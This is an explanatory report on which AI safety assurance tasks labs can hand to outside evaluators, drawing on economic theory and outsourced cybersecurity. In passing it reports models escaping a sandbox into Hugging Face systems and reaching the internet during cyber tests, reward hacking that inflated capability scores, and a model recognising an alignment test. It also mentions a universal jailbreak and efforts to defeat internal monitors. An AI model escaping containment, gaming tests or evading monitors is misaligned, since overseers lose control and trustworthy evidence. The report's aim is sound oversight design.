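# Which parts of AI safety assurance can be delegated to outside vendors

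## The safety work of an AI lab and the outsiders who do some of it

AI safety assurance is the work of finding out, and showing others, whether an AI system and its safeguards are safe enough. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, do much of this work with their own staff. They also bring in commercial vendors, nonprofit research groups, government institutes and, increasingly, auditors. A lab delegates a task when it has an outsider do something the lab would otherwise do itself, but remains answerable for the result.

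Outside help is useful to a lab because testing comes in bursts before a release, and some of it calls for biologists or professional hackers whom the lab may not want on its permanent staff. It is less clear which tasks an outsider can do well without inside knowledge of the lab.

### Four functions

Safety assurance at a lab covers four functions: capability evaluation, red-teaming, monitoring and incident response.

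Capability evaluation means testing what a model can do, especially what could cause serious harm. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how AI models perform on long technical tasks, examined whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR had ten business days of access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. It used five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

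Red-teaming means attacking a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses before others do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. They found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used OpenAI's coding agent to build software that repeated the pattern automatically through long sessions.

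Monitoring means continuously checking what users and AI agents do with a model and having someone judge the resulting alerts. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step work.) Anthropic monitors the agents that work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that an employee of METR, an outside organization, spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat some of those monitors while Anthropic continued to run them. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

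Incident response means containing, investigating, reporting and repairing a safety failure. In 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the models had done.

### Five steps in every function

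For every safety function, someone has to decide what to test or watch for, build the tools, run them, interpret the results and act on them.

| Step | Capability evaluation | Red-teaming | Monitoring | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Which abilities to measure, and what level is worrying | Which attackers to imitate | Which behaviour should raise an alert | Which events count as incidents, and what to investigate |
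| Building | Tasks and scoring rules | Attack prompts and scripts | Automatic detectors and review queues | Logs and forensic tools |
| Running | Putting the model through the tasks | Carrying out the attacks | Scanning activity | Gathering evidence |
| Interpreting | Whether the score reflects real ability | How much damage a real attacker could do | Whether an alert is a true alarm | What caused the failure and how far it spread |
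| Acting | Setting the risk level and deciding on release | Repairing the safeguard | Blocking a user or stopping an agent | Containing, reporting and repairing |

"Can a lab delegate red-teaming?" therefore has no single answer, because the steps demand different things of whoever does them.

An outsider who decides what to test may choose a different question from the lab's. METR did not set out to verify that Claude Opus 5.5 complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so Anthropic still had to answer that question. But specialists can be very useful in deciding what to test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, notes that biosecurity experts can spot dangerous uses of biology that AI researchers miss.

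Building testing tools takes inside knowledge, but outsiders can build good tests if the lab tells them what it has learned about its own model. Much of a model's measured ability depends on the harness, the software that manages its tools, memory and retries. On OpenAI's simulated cyberattack exercises, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant context. A tester who left out this feature would have underestimated what a capable attacker could do with the model. Measured ability also depends on how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) the model is allowed to use. When the AI Security Institute raised the limit in its own cyber exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of that range. OpenAI now gives outside evaluators guidance on how to get the strongest performance from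 its models.

Running the tests is the easiest step to delegate, since it mostly takes access and computing power, but practical problems still arise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists tight caps on the number of requests, software faults that appear only after hours of testing, and model updates that invalidate half-finished work. Tests can also exceed their intended limits. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during cyber evaluations at outside testing partners.

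One person's judgement in interpreting test results can change the answer severalfold. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, but this fell to about 6 after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model earns credit through a flaw in the test without doing the task. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of such cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run on the same harness. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives estimates of 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, though the higher figure is outside the range that METR considers reliable. METR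 is an outsider, so these cases hardly show that interpretation must stay in the lab. They do mean that a lab that buys a test score also relies on the tester's judgement, which it can question only if it sees how the model got its results.

Acting on safety findings stays with the lab almost by definition. OpenAI itself places its three GPT-5.6 models in its "High" category for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and chooses the safeguards to match, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the models' safety tests. Outsiders can influence this step. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the British and American government institutes with concrete improvements to the company's systems, but OpenAI had to make the changes. A lab could authorise a vendor to suspend accounts or halt an agent, but the vendor would be using the lab's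 authority.

### Who the outsiders are

Labelling and testing firms do high-volume work, supplying workers who write prompts, rate a model's answers or sort examples, under instructions that the client usually writes. Specialist evaluators sell or contribute scarcer skills. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by AI models, SecureBio on biological risks, and Gray Swan and Haize Labs on breaking safeguards.

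Many specialists, including METR and SecureBio, are nonprofits, so the kinds of outsider overlap. Government institutes have the most people. The UK's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has between 21 and 50 staff. They also estimate that the nonprofits and government institutes devoted to frontier AI safety evaluation employ only a few hundred people full-time in total, which limits how much work labs could hand over.

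Auditors are the newest of these outsiders. Accredited firms have long certified companies' ordinary computer security, and some labs use them. An audit of a lab's AI safety is broader. As Brundage and colleagues define it, auditors with deep access to non-public information evaluate the lab's systems and practices against relevant standards and verify its specific claims. In January 2026 they wrote that no such audit regime yet existed. Law is now creating demand for one. Charnock and colleagues point to Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

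It is hard to tell from an outside organisation's name whether it is a vendor, paid to do the lab's safety work, or an independent assessor, which forms its own judgement of the lab's claims. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, offers a usable test of independence for assessors who work inside a lab. The lab must not own or govern the evaluator, the two must have no other significant business together, and no payment may depend on the findings. A labelling firm that earns most of its income from a lab's training-data contracts would fail the second condition, even if its testers were honest.

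### Doing the work and checking it

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a report that sorts outside assessments by purpose into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Only supplementation is delegation in the strict sense, though people often describe all three as "outsourcing".

In confirmation, outsiders examine an assessment the lab has already done. They may rerun its key tests, review whether the tests measure what they should, or trace the whole argument from evidence to conclusion. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one case. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained it as a malicious user might, to see how dangerous it could become. Few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods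 and results over several weeks rather than repeat the work. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for declining others. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation.

Robustness means testing the lab's safety claims with different methods that the outsider chooses. For example, Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its deployment, to see whether it would underperform on purpose. The model still answered correctly. Apollo also read the model's written reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised an alignment test in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples. These signs, which were not visible in the scores, make the good result harder to trust.

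Supplementation is for cases where a lab lacks expertise or staff. The Forum describes such work as "less about evaluating claims" than about designing specialised assessments or adding capacity in busy periods. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version of each model that refuses no requests. The experts scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice and an expert like themselves, and OpenAI used their answers in its own assessment.

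An outsider's work is delegated if the lab's assessment would be incomplete without it, and a check if the lab would still have its own assessment. Without the gpt-oss reviewers or Apollo, OpenAI would still have had its own assessment, though with less reason for anyone to believe it, but without the biology panel, part of the assessment would have been missing. The type of activity alone doesn't determine whether work is delegated. The Forum lists adversarial testing under robustness, yet a lab that hires red-teamers because it has too few of its own has delegated that testing.

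According to the Forum, supplementary experts need to work closely with the lab's teams, while robustness testing benefits from separation. One firm therefore cannot easily do both on the same piece of work. Brundage and colleagues describe how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited arrangements at the energy company Enron that it had helped to design as a consultant. Enron paid it about $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing.

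### What insiders know and may do

Much of the disagreement over delegation is about internal knowledge. Here the term covers the unwritten know-how, non-public facts, and authority to act on the lab's systems that insiders have and outsiders lack.

Know-how includes a researcher's sense of which harness suits a new model, or which odd result is a known fault. A lab can write some of it down, as OpenAI does in its guidance to evaluators, and outsiders can learn more by working alongside staff. Non-public facts include training data, internal test results, and which of the company's agents its monitors cover. A lab can disclose these if it is willing. When METR (2026) reported on Claude Mythos 5.2 using API access and some information from Anthropic, it referred readers who wanted the broader picture to a later assessment that drew on "much more internal information". Briefing outsiders does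 not give them the authority to retrain a model, change an agent's permissions or postpone a release.

Supporters of outside work say that it brings skill, capacity and credibility. Outsiders do bring skill, especially in fields such as biosecurity. It is less clear that they add capacity while the whole field has only a few hundred people. Credibility is a strong argument for having outsiders check a lab's work, since labs have commercial reasons to judge their own models safe, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. But it does little to justify delegating the work itself, because a vendor who follows the lab's instructions in running its tests gives the public little more reason to trust the result than the lab's own staff would.

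The case for insiders is that they know the system and can change it. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own association, predictably holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal work, but some of the best evidence for this view comes from independent evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. It says that tests of the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

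Apollo's remedy is to give outsiders the same access as employees, an arrangement known as embedded assessment. Assessors could then learn many of the non-public facts and, with time, some of the know-how. They might still lack a clear claim to check. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not normally make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. The lab would also keep the authority to act on the findings. Charnock and colleagues, who want continuous access of this kind, still recommend that a senior employee of the lab be accountable for its response.

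## What economic theory says about buying safety work

In economics, the make-or-buy decision is the choice between doing a task in-house and paying another firm to do it. Economists developed their theories of this decision for prisons, schools and sales forces, but the conditions that matter in those theories also differ sharply between safety tasks.

### Why firms do anything themselves

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that firms exist, rather than people organising all production by trading with one another, because trading has costs. A buyer must discover the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each transaction. A single long contract saves some of that expense, but the longer it runs, the less the buyer can foresee what it will want. The buyer cares which of several tasks the supplier ends up doing, while the supplier may not, so the contract describes the service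 in general terms and lets the buyer settle the details later. Once the buyer directs the work, the arrangement starts to resemble a firm. Coase expected this more often with services than with goods, because a buyer can state the main features of goods in advance.

A lab that signs a year-long red-teaming contract in January does not know what its autumn model will be able to do. It will want to redirect the testers as results come in. It can tell its own staff to test something else, but it may have to renegotiate with a vendor.

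Taken alone, the argument implies that a single firm would do all production. Coase replied that the costs of management also rise as a firm takes on more kinds of work, because its managers make more mistakes about where to put people and money. The firm stops growing when organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying from outside.

Coase said little about which transactions belong inside a firm. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Williamson gives most weight to asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value in any other use. Complex contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee everything. Some work also needs investments of this kind, which can include what people learn by doing it. Many firms may bid for the first contract, but few can compete with the incumbent for the renewal, and by then the buyer and supplier depend on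 each other. If something unforeseen happens when the stakes are high, each has reason to press its own advantage rather than adapt. If the two were departments of the same firm, a common boss could settle the dispute.

A lab and its vendor come to depend on each other when the work requires knowledge that is hard to transfer. If a vendor spends six months learning a lab's harness, logs and known faults, its other clients have little use for that knowledge, and a rival would need months to acquire it. Other knowledge is useful to many clients and easier to sell. The economist Frank Knight had argued that firms exist because people with better judgement direct the work of others. Coase answered that such people can sell their advice instead, as business advisers already do. A virologist, for example, can tell an AI lab which experimental steps amateurs usually fail at without knowing how the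 lab trained its model.

A lab can reduce its dependence on a vendor by making the work it buys less specialized. Williamson notes that buyers can redesign what they buy in this way, with some loss of performance. With a standard testing interface, more vendors could compete for a lab's work, though their tests might fit its systems less closely.

The lab could also buy the vendor, leave it alone, and intervene only when coordination would help. Williamson doubts this would work, because nobody can enforce the lab's promise to leave the vendor alone. The lab would control the accounts and could shift profits to itself, the acquired staff would have less reason to look after assets they no longer own, and office politics increases as the firm grows. Bringing the work in-house therefore improves coordination but weakens incentives.

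Researchers had run more than 800 empirical tests of transaction cost theory by 2006, and Williamson reports that the results broadly support it. The results are good evidence about how firms divide up their work, but much weaker evidence that a lab's own staff would find more dangers than a vendor's would.

### Savings that no contract forbids

Even a buyer with many suppliers to choose from may get poor work if the contract cannot describe good work. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, model a government that can run a service with its own employees or contract it out. Whoever runs the service can put effort into cutting costs, into improving quality, or both:

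B = B₀ − b(e) + β(i)

C = C₀ − c(e)

B is the benefit to society, and C is the provider's cost, excluding its effort. B₀ and C₀ are the values of B and C for the basic service in the contract. The other terms apply fairly easily to safety testing.

| Symbol | Meaning in the model | Example in safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| e | Effort put into cutting costs | Looking for cheaper ways to review results |
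| c(e) | Cost saved | Fewer hours of expert review |
| b(e) | Quality lost through the saving | False results that experts would have caught |
| i | Effort put into improving quality | Devising better tests |
| β(i) | Value of the improvement, minus its cost | Dangers that only the better tests reveal |
| λ | Share of the gains that the government loses if it replaces the employee behind them | Know-how that leaves with a member of the lab's staff |

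Buyer and provider can both observe quality, but neither can prove it to a court, so they cannot write the damage from cost-cutting, b, or the benefit of improvements, β, into an enforceable contract. For society, cost-cutting should stop when the saving from one more unit of effort equals the cost of that effort plus the damage it causes. This happens when c′(e) − b′(e) = 1, where the prime marks the effect of one more unit of effort. A private contractor controls the facility and needs no permission to save money, so it ignores the damage and continues until c′(e) = 1. To be paid for an improvement, it must bargain with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. The contractor therefore stops improving quality when ½β′(i) = 1, although the best stopping point for society is β′(i) = 1.

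An employee needs permission for any change, so the damage from cost-cutting is weighed against the saving, but the employee receives only λ/2 of the net gain from a saving or an improvement, where λ reflects how hard the employee is to replace. Someone easy to replace has a λ near zero and little reason to attempt either. In the model, contractors are therefore always cheaper, but the quality of their work may be higher or lower. In-house work is clearly better when cost-cutting destroys almost as much value as it saves and either improvements matter little or employees are hard to replace.

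Suppose a vendor would have to spend $40,000 for experts to read the transcripts of a model's successful runs, and finding the false successes would be worth $35,000 to the lab. If the contract requires only a score, the vendor gains $40,000 by skipping the review. Employees would need the lab's permission to skip it, and the lab would gain only $5,000 by agreeing. Hart and colleagues assume that the damage from cutting a cost never exceeds the money saved. That assumption can easily fail in safety work, since missing a model's ability to help build a weapon could cause damage vastly greater than a few weeks of experts' wages. When it fails, the case against letting a contractor decide what to skip is stronger than in their economic model.

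The obvious remedy is a better contract, but prison contracts show that even detailed ones can leave gaps. The American Correctional Association publishes 463 standards for adult prisons, some of which specify the number of meals and their calories. A 1990 contract in Nashville relied on these standards and also placed three government employees permanently in the prison, one of them to monitor performance. But the standards require little more of the use of force than that it be justifiable and a last resort, and they leave the quality of guards largely to the contractor.

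In one Tennessee comparison, a private prison reported 214 injuries in fifteen months, against 21 and 51 at two state prisons. The state still rated all three highly and warned that they might report injuries differently. A private detention centre in New Jersey had hired former warehouse guards, who ran away when a riot broke out in 1995 and called the police from a pay phone. A few cases like these cannot establish how often contractors skimp on quality, but here they skimped on things that the contracts described badly or that nobody enforced.

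Hart and colleagues favour private suppliers for weapons, because a government can write precise performance requirements and test against them. For foreign policy they favour civil servants, because nobody can describe in advance what the work will require. Testing a model on a fixed set of questions with known answers is close to buying weapons, while searching a new model for anything dangerous is closer to foreign policy.

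The model fits AI labs less well in one respect, because it assumes a government that wants what is best for society. A lab under commercial pressure may prefer cheap tests that find nothing, and then requiring its permission protects nobody. Delegating the work would not solve this, and even auditors may be lenient with a company that chooses and pays them.

### Paying for what the buyer can count

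A lab might try to keep a vendor diligent by paying for results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this can backfire. For example, if a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, teachers may put more effort into the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides time between a task the buyer can measure and one the buyer cannot. An hour on either takes the same effort, and the job is worthless to the buyer if the unmeasured task gets no attention. Any bonus for the measured task would lead the worker to spend every hour on it, so the best contract is a flat fee, even for a worker who does not mind financial risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common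 and disruptive. Commercial builders do sign contracts that reward it, because their clients can specify and monitor quality.

Paying a red-teaming vendor for each successful attack would encourage it to submit many small variations on one known jailbreak rather than search slowly for a new kind. Paying for each completed capability evaluation run would discourage a vendor from stopping to check whether the test measures the right ability.

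Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people paid a flat fee will willingly do a certain amount of work and need a bonus only to go beyond it. That is plausible for a specialist evaluator with a reputation to protect, but less so for a labelling firm that hires hundreds of temporary workers. The buyer can also limit what else the workers do with their time, which is easier with employees than with an outside firm. The theory therefore predicts that firms will keep hard-to-measure work in-house. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics companies in which the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of an in-house sales force.

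Their other remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. A lab could pay a vendor for each run of a fixed test and have salaried reviewers decide what the results mean.

### When the client can shirk too

In the cases so far, only the supplier could skimp. In outsourced computer security the client can too, for example by leaving its own systems unpatched while a managed security provider monitors the network. Economists call the problem double moral hazard when both sides can skimp.

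The usual security contract requires the provider to refund money to the client after a breach. According to *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*, such a contract cannot induce the right effort from both parties. If a breach costs the client $10 million, a full refund gives the provider a strong incentive to prevent it but leaves the client with no financial reason to help. With a refund of $5 million, each bears half the loss, so each does too little. The proposed solution is a contract among the provider and at least two clients, with payments among them that depend on who suffers a breach. For AI safety, rival labs would have to agree to pay one another after a failure, which seems unlikely any time soon.

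A vendor can run careless tests, and an AI lab can supply an outdated model or withhold the settings that bring out the model's full ability. If the vendor then misses a danger, each can plausibly blame the other.

A refund also requires somebody to notice the breach. Companies commonly hire one provider both to prevent breaches and to detect them. *Outsourcing Information Security* finds that this gives the provider a significant disincentive to look for breaches. Each one it finds is evidence against its own prevention work. Hiring separate firms eases that problem but creates another conflict of incentives. Whoever builds a lab's safeguards, whether a vendor or the lab's own team, is therefore a poor choice as their only tester.

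*A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding the Information Security outsourcing Market* concludes that clients should pay a provider based on performance if it can shirk, and pay a constant fee if it cannot. This is compatible with Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about performance pay, which applies when the measure of performance leaves out something important. For example, tying a monitoring vendor's pay to how quickly it reviews alerts makes sense only if the lab can also tell whether the vendor judged them correctly. Clients that share a provider also share some of its faults, a risk that Hui, Hui and Yue (2012) call system interdependency in *Information Security Outsourcing with System Interdependency and Mandatory Security Requirement*.

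### The intelligent customer

All these remedies assume a buyer who can recognise good work. Nuclear regulators require buyers to have this ability. *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that every company with a nuclear site licence should be an "intelligent customer". Such a company can work out where and when it needs outside work, specify and supervise that work, set standards for it, and judge whether to accept the result. The company cannot delegate its overall responsibility for safety, and its board is the ultimate intelligent customer.

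Buying safety work can still make sense for a company that must employ people who understand it because, according to ONR, judging an analysis takes less expertise than producing one. When contractors write a safety case, the structured argument that a plant is safe, the company need not be able to do the detailed analysis itself. It must be able to confirm that the contractors are qualified, that their method is suitable and that they have used the right data and assumptions. It must also know enough to challenge their conclusions and to lead in presenting the safety case to the regulator.

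Those skills may fade if a company contracts out all the work that uses them. ONR therefore expects a company that plans to contract out much of its technical work to assess how its own capability might decline. When a company builds a new reactor, the designer at first holds much of the knowledge of the plant, so ONR expects the company to plan how and when it will bring that knowledge in-house as construction proceeds.

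The expertise doesn't always have to come from employees. ONR accepts embedded contractors, who train and work under the company's arrangements, as part of the company's core capability. However, it always treats the reactor's designer as an external resource, even if the designer has a lasting role. In its purchasing guidance, ONR reserves the intelligent customer role for the licensee.

ONR lists the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010 and the Buncefield oil depot fire of 2005 among the events to which decisions about contractors directly contributed. Being an intelligent customer is harder in AI safety than in nuclear engineering, where standards are much more settled, but the basic requirement is the same. For example, a lab that buys a time-horizon estimate from METR needs someone who would think to ask how many of the model's successes were reward hacking.

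### How far spot checks go

An intelligent customer cannot redo everything it buys, so it checks a sample. How much this reveals depends on how common the faults are.

Suppose 5% of a vendor's test runs are faulty, perhaps because the scoring software marks some wrong answers as right. The chance that 50 randomly chosen runs are all sound is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so a lab that rechecks 50 runs has about a 92% chance of finding at least one fault. If the vendor has done thousands of runs, rechecking 50 adds little work.

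Now suppose that the fault, such as the model getting out of its test environment, occurs in one run in 10,000. Rechecking 50 runs has only a 0.5% chance of finding an example (1 − 0.9999^50). To have a 95% chance, the lab must recheck about 30,000 runs, which more or less repeats the vendor's work.

Both calculations assume that the lab picks runs at random and that a recheck always exposes the fault. If reviewers recognise only half of the faulty runs they recheck, the 92% falls to about 72% and the 30,000 rises to about 60,000. If the vendor knows in advance which runs the lab will examine, both figures are nearly meaningless.

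Spot checks work well against routine carelessness but poorly against rare disasters. Inspecting how the vendor works is a better way to prevent those disasters. For example, one competent review of whether a test machine can reach the internet does more to prevent them than rechecking thousands of scores.

### Producing facts and judging them

To judge whether a lab's model is safe enough, somebody must weigh the test results, however accurate, together with everything else known about the model, its safeguards and the company. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues in a post on the online forum LessWrong that producing facts and analysing the evidence are different jobs, and that one organisation need not do both.

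Buck's first reason is that fact production and evidence analysis probably call for different skills. A penetration tester, who breaks into computer systems to find their weaknesses, does not obviously gain from working at the organisation that writes the overall risk assessment. Buck also suspects that, in the period of greatest risk, outsiders should produce only a small part of the relevant facts and the company should report the rest. The overall assessor would then usually be several steps removed from any particular test. Buck counts METR's dangerous-capability evaluations as fact production and its review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as evidence analysis. Buck finds it odd that proposals such as *Frontier AI Auditing* so often treat the two as one activity.

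An assessor who uses facts supplied by the company depends on its honesty, and the company knows which facts would embarrass it. The obvious safeguard is to have outsiders gather the facts that the company has the most reason to misrepresent, and to let the assessor see raw records as well as summaries.

The boundary is also less clean than Buck's categories suggest. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended so heavily on how METR counted the model's cheating that nobody else could take it as a plain fact and analyse it afterwards. For results like that, whoever assesses the overall risk needs to understand how the tester scored the runs. Still, the division of labour is a sensible default, and it agrees with Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate work that is easy to measure from work that is not. It also means the lab produces much of the evidence, even when outsiders make the final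 judgement.

### Four tests for a safety task

Before delegating a step of any safety function, a lab can ask four things.

A lab can specify a set of tasks, a scoring rule and a token budget in advance, but not what an imaginative attacker should try next. It can still hire a vendor to come up with attacks, though it should probably pay a flat fee, choose the vendor by reputation and expect to redirect the work along the way.

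The safest work for a lab to buy is work whose quality it can verify for much less than the work itself would cost. A single contract can include both results that are easy to check and results that are not. A red team may need weeks to find a jailbreak that the lab can confirm in minutes by trying it. But if the red team reports that it found nothing, the lab can't tell whether the safeguard is strong or the search was careless without paying for another search.

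**Does the work need internal knowledge?** A lab can share facts with a vendor quickly. Once a vendor has spent months acquiring the lab's know-how, however, the lab comes to depend on that vendor. The authority to act stays with the lab.

**Can the lab change vendors?** ONR tells its inspectors to consider how scarce a contractor's services are, how much site-specific knowledge the task needs and how readily the company could find replacements. Frontier AI evaluation is a small field, so a lab may have few alternatives. Being able to switch also gives a vendor a reason to do good work only if the lab notices bad work. Hart and colleagues make this point about hospitals, where patients often can't tell that their care was poor and so don't go elsewhere. A lab that can switch easily can also drop a vendor for finding too many problems.

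Failing one of these tests does not necessarily mean a step should stay in-house, because the lab's own staff may do it badly too. Theory alone cannot establish how often vendors skimp on safety tests, how much damage that does, or whether employees under pressure to release a model would do better. Williamson concedes that economists once used transaction costs to explain any arrangement after the fact, and he insists on comparing real arrangements only with feasible alternatives. If a lab has no biologists on staff, the alternative to an imperfect outside panel may be to release the model without any expert biological testing.

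## Outsourced computer security: surveys, field studies and incidents

Firms have bought computer security from outside vendors for decades, and much of it resembles the safety work of an AI lab. They hire vendors to attack their defences, monitor their systems and investigate breaches. Their experience shows which tasks firms delegate and what tends to go wrong between client and vendor.

### What a security operations centre does

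A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that detects and responds to cyberattacks on an organisation. Its role is to limit the damage from attacks that get past the organisation's preventive defences, according to *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

The work starts with logs, the records computers and applications keep of what happens on them. *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a 2023 post by David S for the NCSC, describes how specialised software takes in these logs, looks for connections between them, checks them against rules and produces alerts. An analyst then triages each alert, deciding whether it deserves investigation. If it does, someone has to find out what the intruder has reached, cut off access by disabling accounts or disconnecting machines, and repair the damage. Many SOCs also arrange attacks on their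 own defences and hunt for intruders who have set off no alert.

*SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock, although the most common size for a fully staffed SOC is only two to ten people. Keeping one analyst on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before counting leave. Keeping two on duty would take nearly all of a ten-person team. A managed security service provider can spread the cost of this staffing across many clients by monitoring their systems from one SOC.

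### What firms hand over

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, has surveyed staff at security operations centres (SOCs) every year for a decade. The 2026 survey drew 444 responses, mostly from people at organisations headquartered in the United States or Europe. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that firms most often outsource penetration testing, digital forensics, threat intelligence and round-the-clock monitoring, and that this pattern has hardly changed in ten years.

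The 2025 survey has the clearer breakdown by function. The percentages below are based on its counts and exclude people who gave no answer for a function. More than 420 people answered for each function.

| Function | In-house only (%) | Shared (%) | Outside only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | 33 | 25 | 42 |
| Red-teaming | 40 | 18 | 42 |
| Digital forensics | 47 | 27 | 25 |
| Threat hunting | 59 | 27 | 14 |
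| Alert triage and escalation | 59 | 29 | 12 |
| Monitoring and detection | 62 | 30 | 9 |
| Incident response | 63 | 31 | 6 |
| Remediation | 72 | 24 | 4 |
| Security planning | 83 | 15 | 2 |

Penetration testers work through an agreed set of systems, while a red team imitates a real attacker and tries to reach a goal, such as the payroll database, by whatever route works. Two-thirds of respondents use outsiders for at least some of their penetration testing. Crowley's explanation, which also applies to AI labs, is that these jobs are specialised and come as separate projects, so a firm would struggle to keep the experts busy all year.

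Firms seem far more willing to outsource the investigation of an attack than the decisions about how to respond to it. About a quarter of respondents leave forensics entirely to outsiders, but only 6% do the same for incident response and 4% for remediation, the repair work. Forensic investigators reconstruct what an intruder did from disks and logs, which takes rare skills that an ordinary firm seldom needs. Incident response can mean deciding to shut down a sales system in the middle of a working day, which takes authority and knowledge of what the shutdown would cost.

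Monitoring falls in between. Few respondents outsource it completely, but nearly a third share it with a provider. Crowley describes two common arrangements. In one, the provider covers nights and weekends. In the other, it triages every alert first and escalates the doubtful ones to the client's staff. In both, the client still needs someone who can judge what the provider sends.

Even firms that respond to incidents themselves need outside help when an incident grows. Crowley advises all of them to be ready to bring in lawyers, insurers, forensic specialists and public relations staff. A firm that waits until the day of the breach to look for them will lose time negotiating contracts and arranging access.

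The surveys show which functions firms outsource, but they did not measure whether firms that outsource a function suffer fewer or less serious breaches. Crowley suggests that the pattern may have stayed stable because it is efficient, or because firms renew, out of inertia, contracts they signed before their own staff became more capable. The largest group of respondents in 2026 came from cybersecurity companies, some of which presumably sell these services.

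Most firms would have trouble answering that question about themselves. The number of incidents handled has been the most widely reported SOC measure for ten years running, and 70% of respondents used it in 2026. Crowley points out that a rising count could mean that the SOC is improving or that attacks are increasing. Providers have the same difficulty. BAE Systems' *Do you trust your MSS provider to defend your digital secrets?* (2025), a supplier's own account of the market, concedes that good performance measures for a SOC are notoriously hard to define, partly because the threats a SOC missed are hard to count. A provider's report of a month with few incidents is therefore as hard to interpret as a red team's report that it found nothing.

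### What the official guidance recommends

Neither of the best-known public guides lists functions that firms must keep in-house. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), from the nonprofit that runs several research centres for the American government, says that no two of the thousands of SOCs are organised the same way. The NCSC's guide also doesn't prescribe one design. Both guides are more specific about what a SOC needs to know and be able to do, which narrows the choice of which functions to keep.

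MITRE's first strategy is to know what you are protecting and why. A security operations centre has to understand the organisation's business, its legal duties, its machines and data, the normal behaviour of its users, and the attackers likely to target it. An experienced provider may know more than its client about attackers, and probably about the law on reporting breaches, but the client starts out knowing much more about its own business, machines and users.

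The second strategy is to give the SOC the authority to do its job. MITRE recommends a written charter, signed by the organisation's executives, that sets out what the SOC may do and what it can expect from other departments. The SOC draws its authority from the organisation it belongs to, but a firm could give an outside provider similar authority by contract, for example by letting it disconnect any laptop that shows signs of ransomware. The firm would have to decide in advance which machines the provider must never touch, so it needs to know which ones the business can't do without.

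MITRE treats red-teaming, threat hunting and forensic analysis as additions for a SOC whose incident response is already mature. Red-teaming and forensics are also among the functions that firms most often outsource. A firm can therefore buy many of the advanced functions while it is still building the basic ones, but it will get less from them. For example, a red team's report on how it got in is of little use to a firm that has nobody able to fix the weaknesses.

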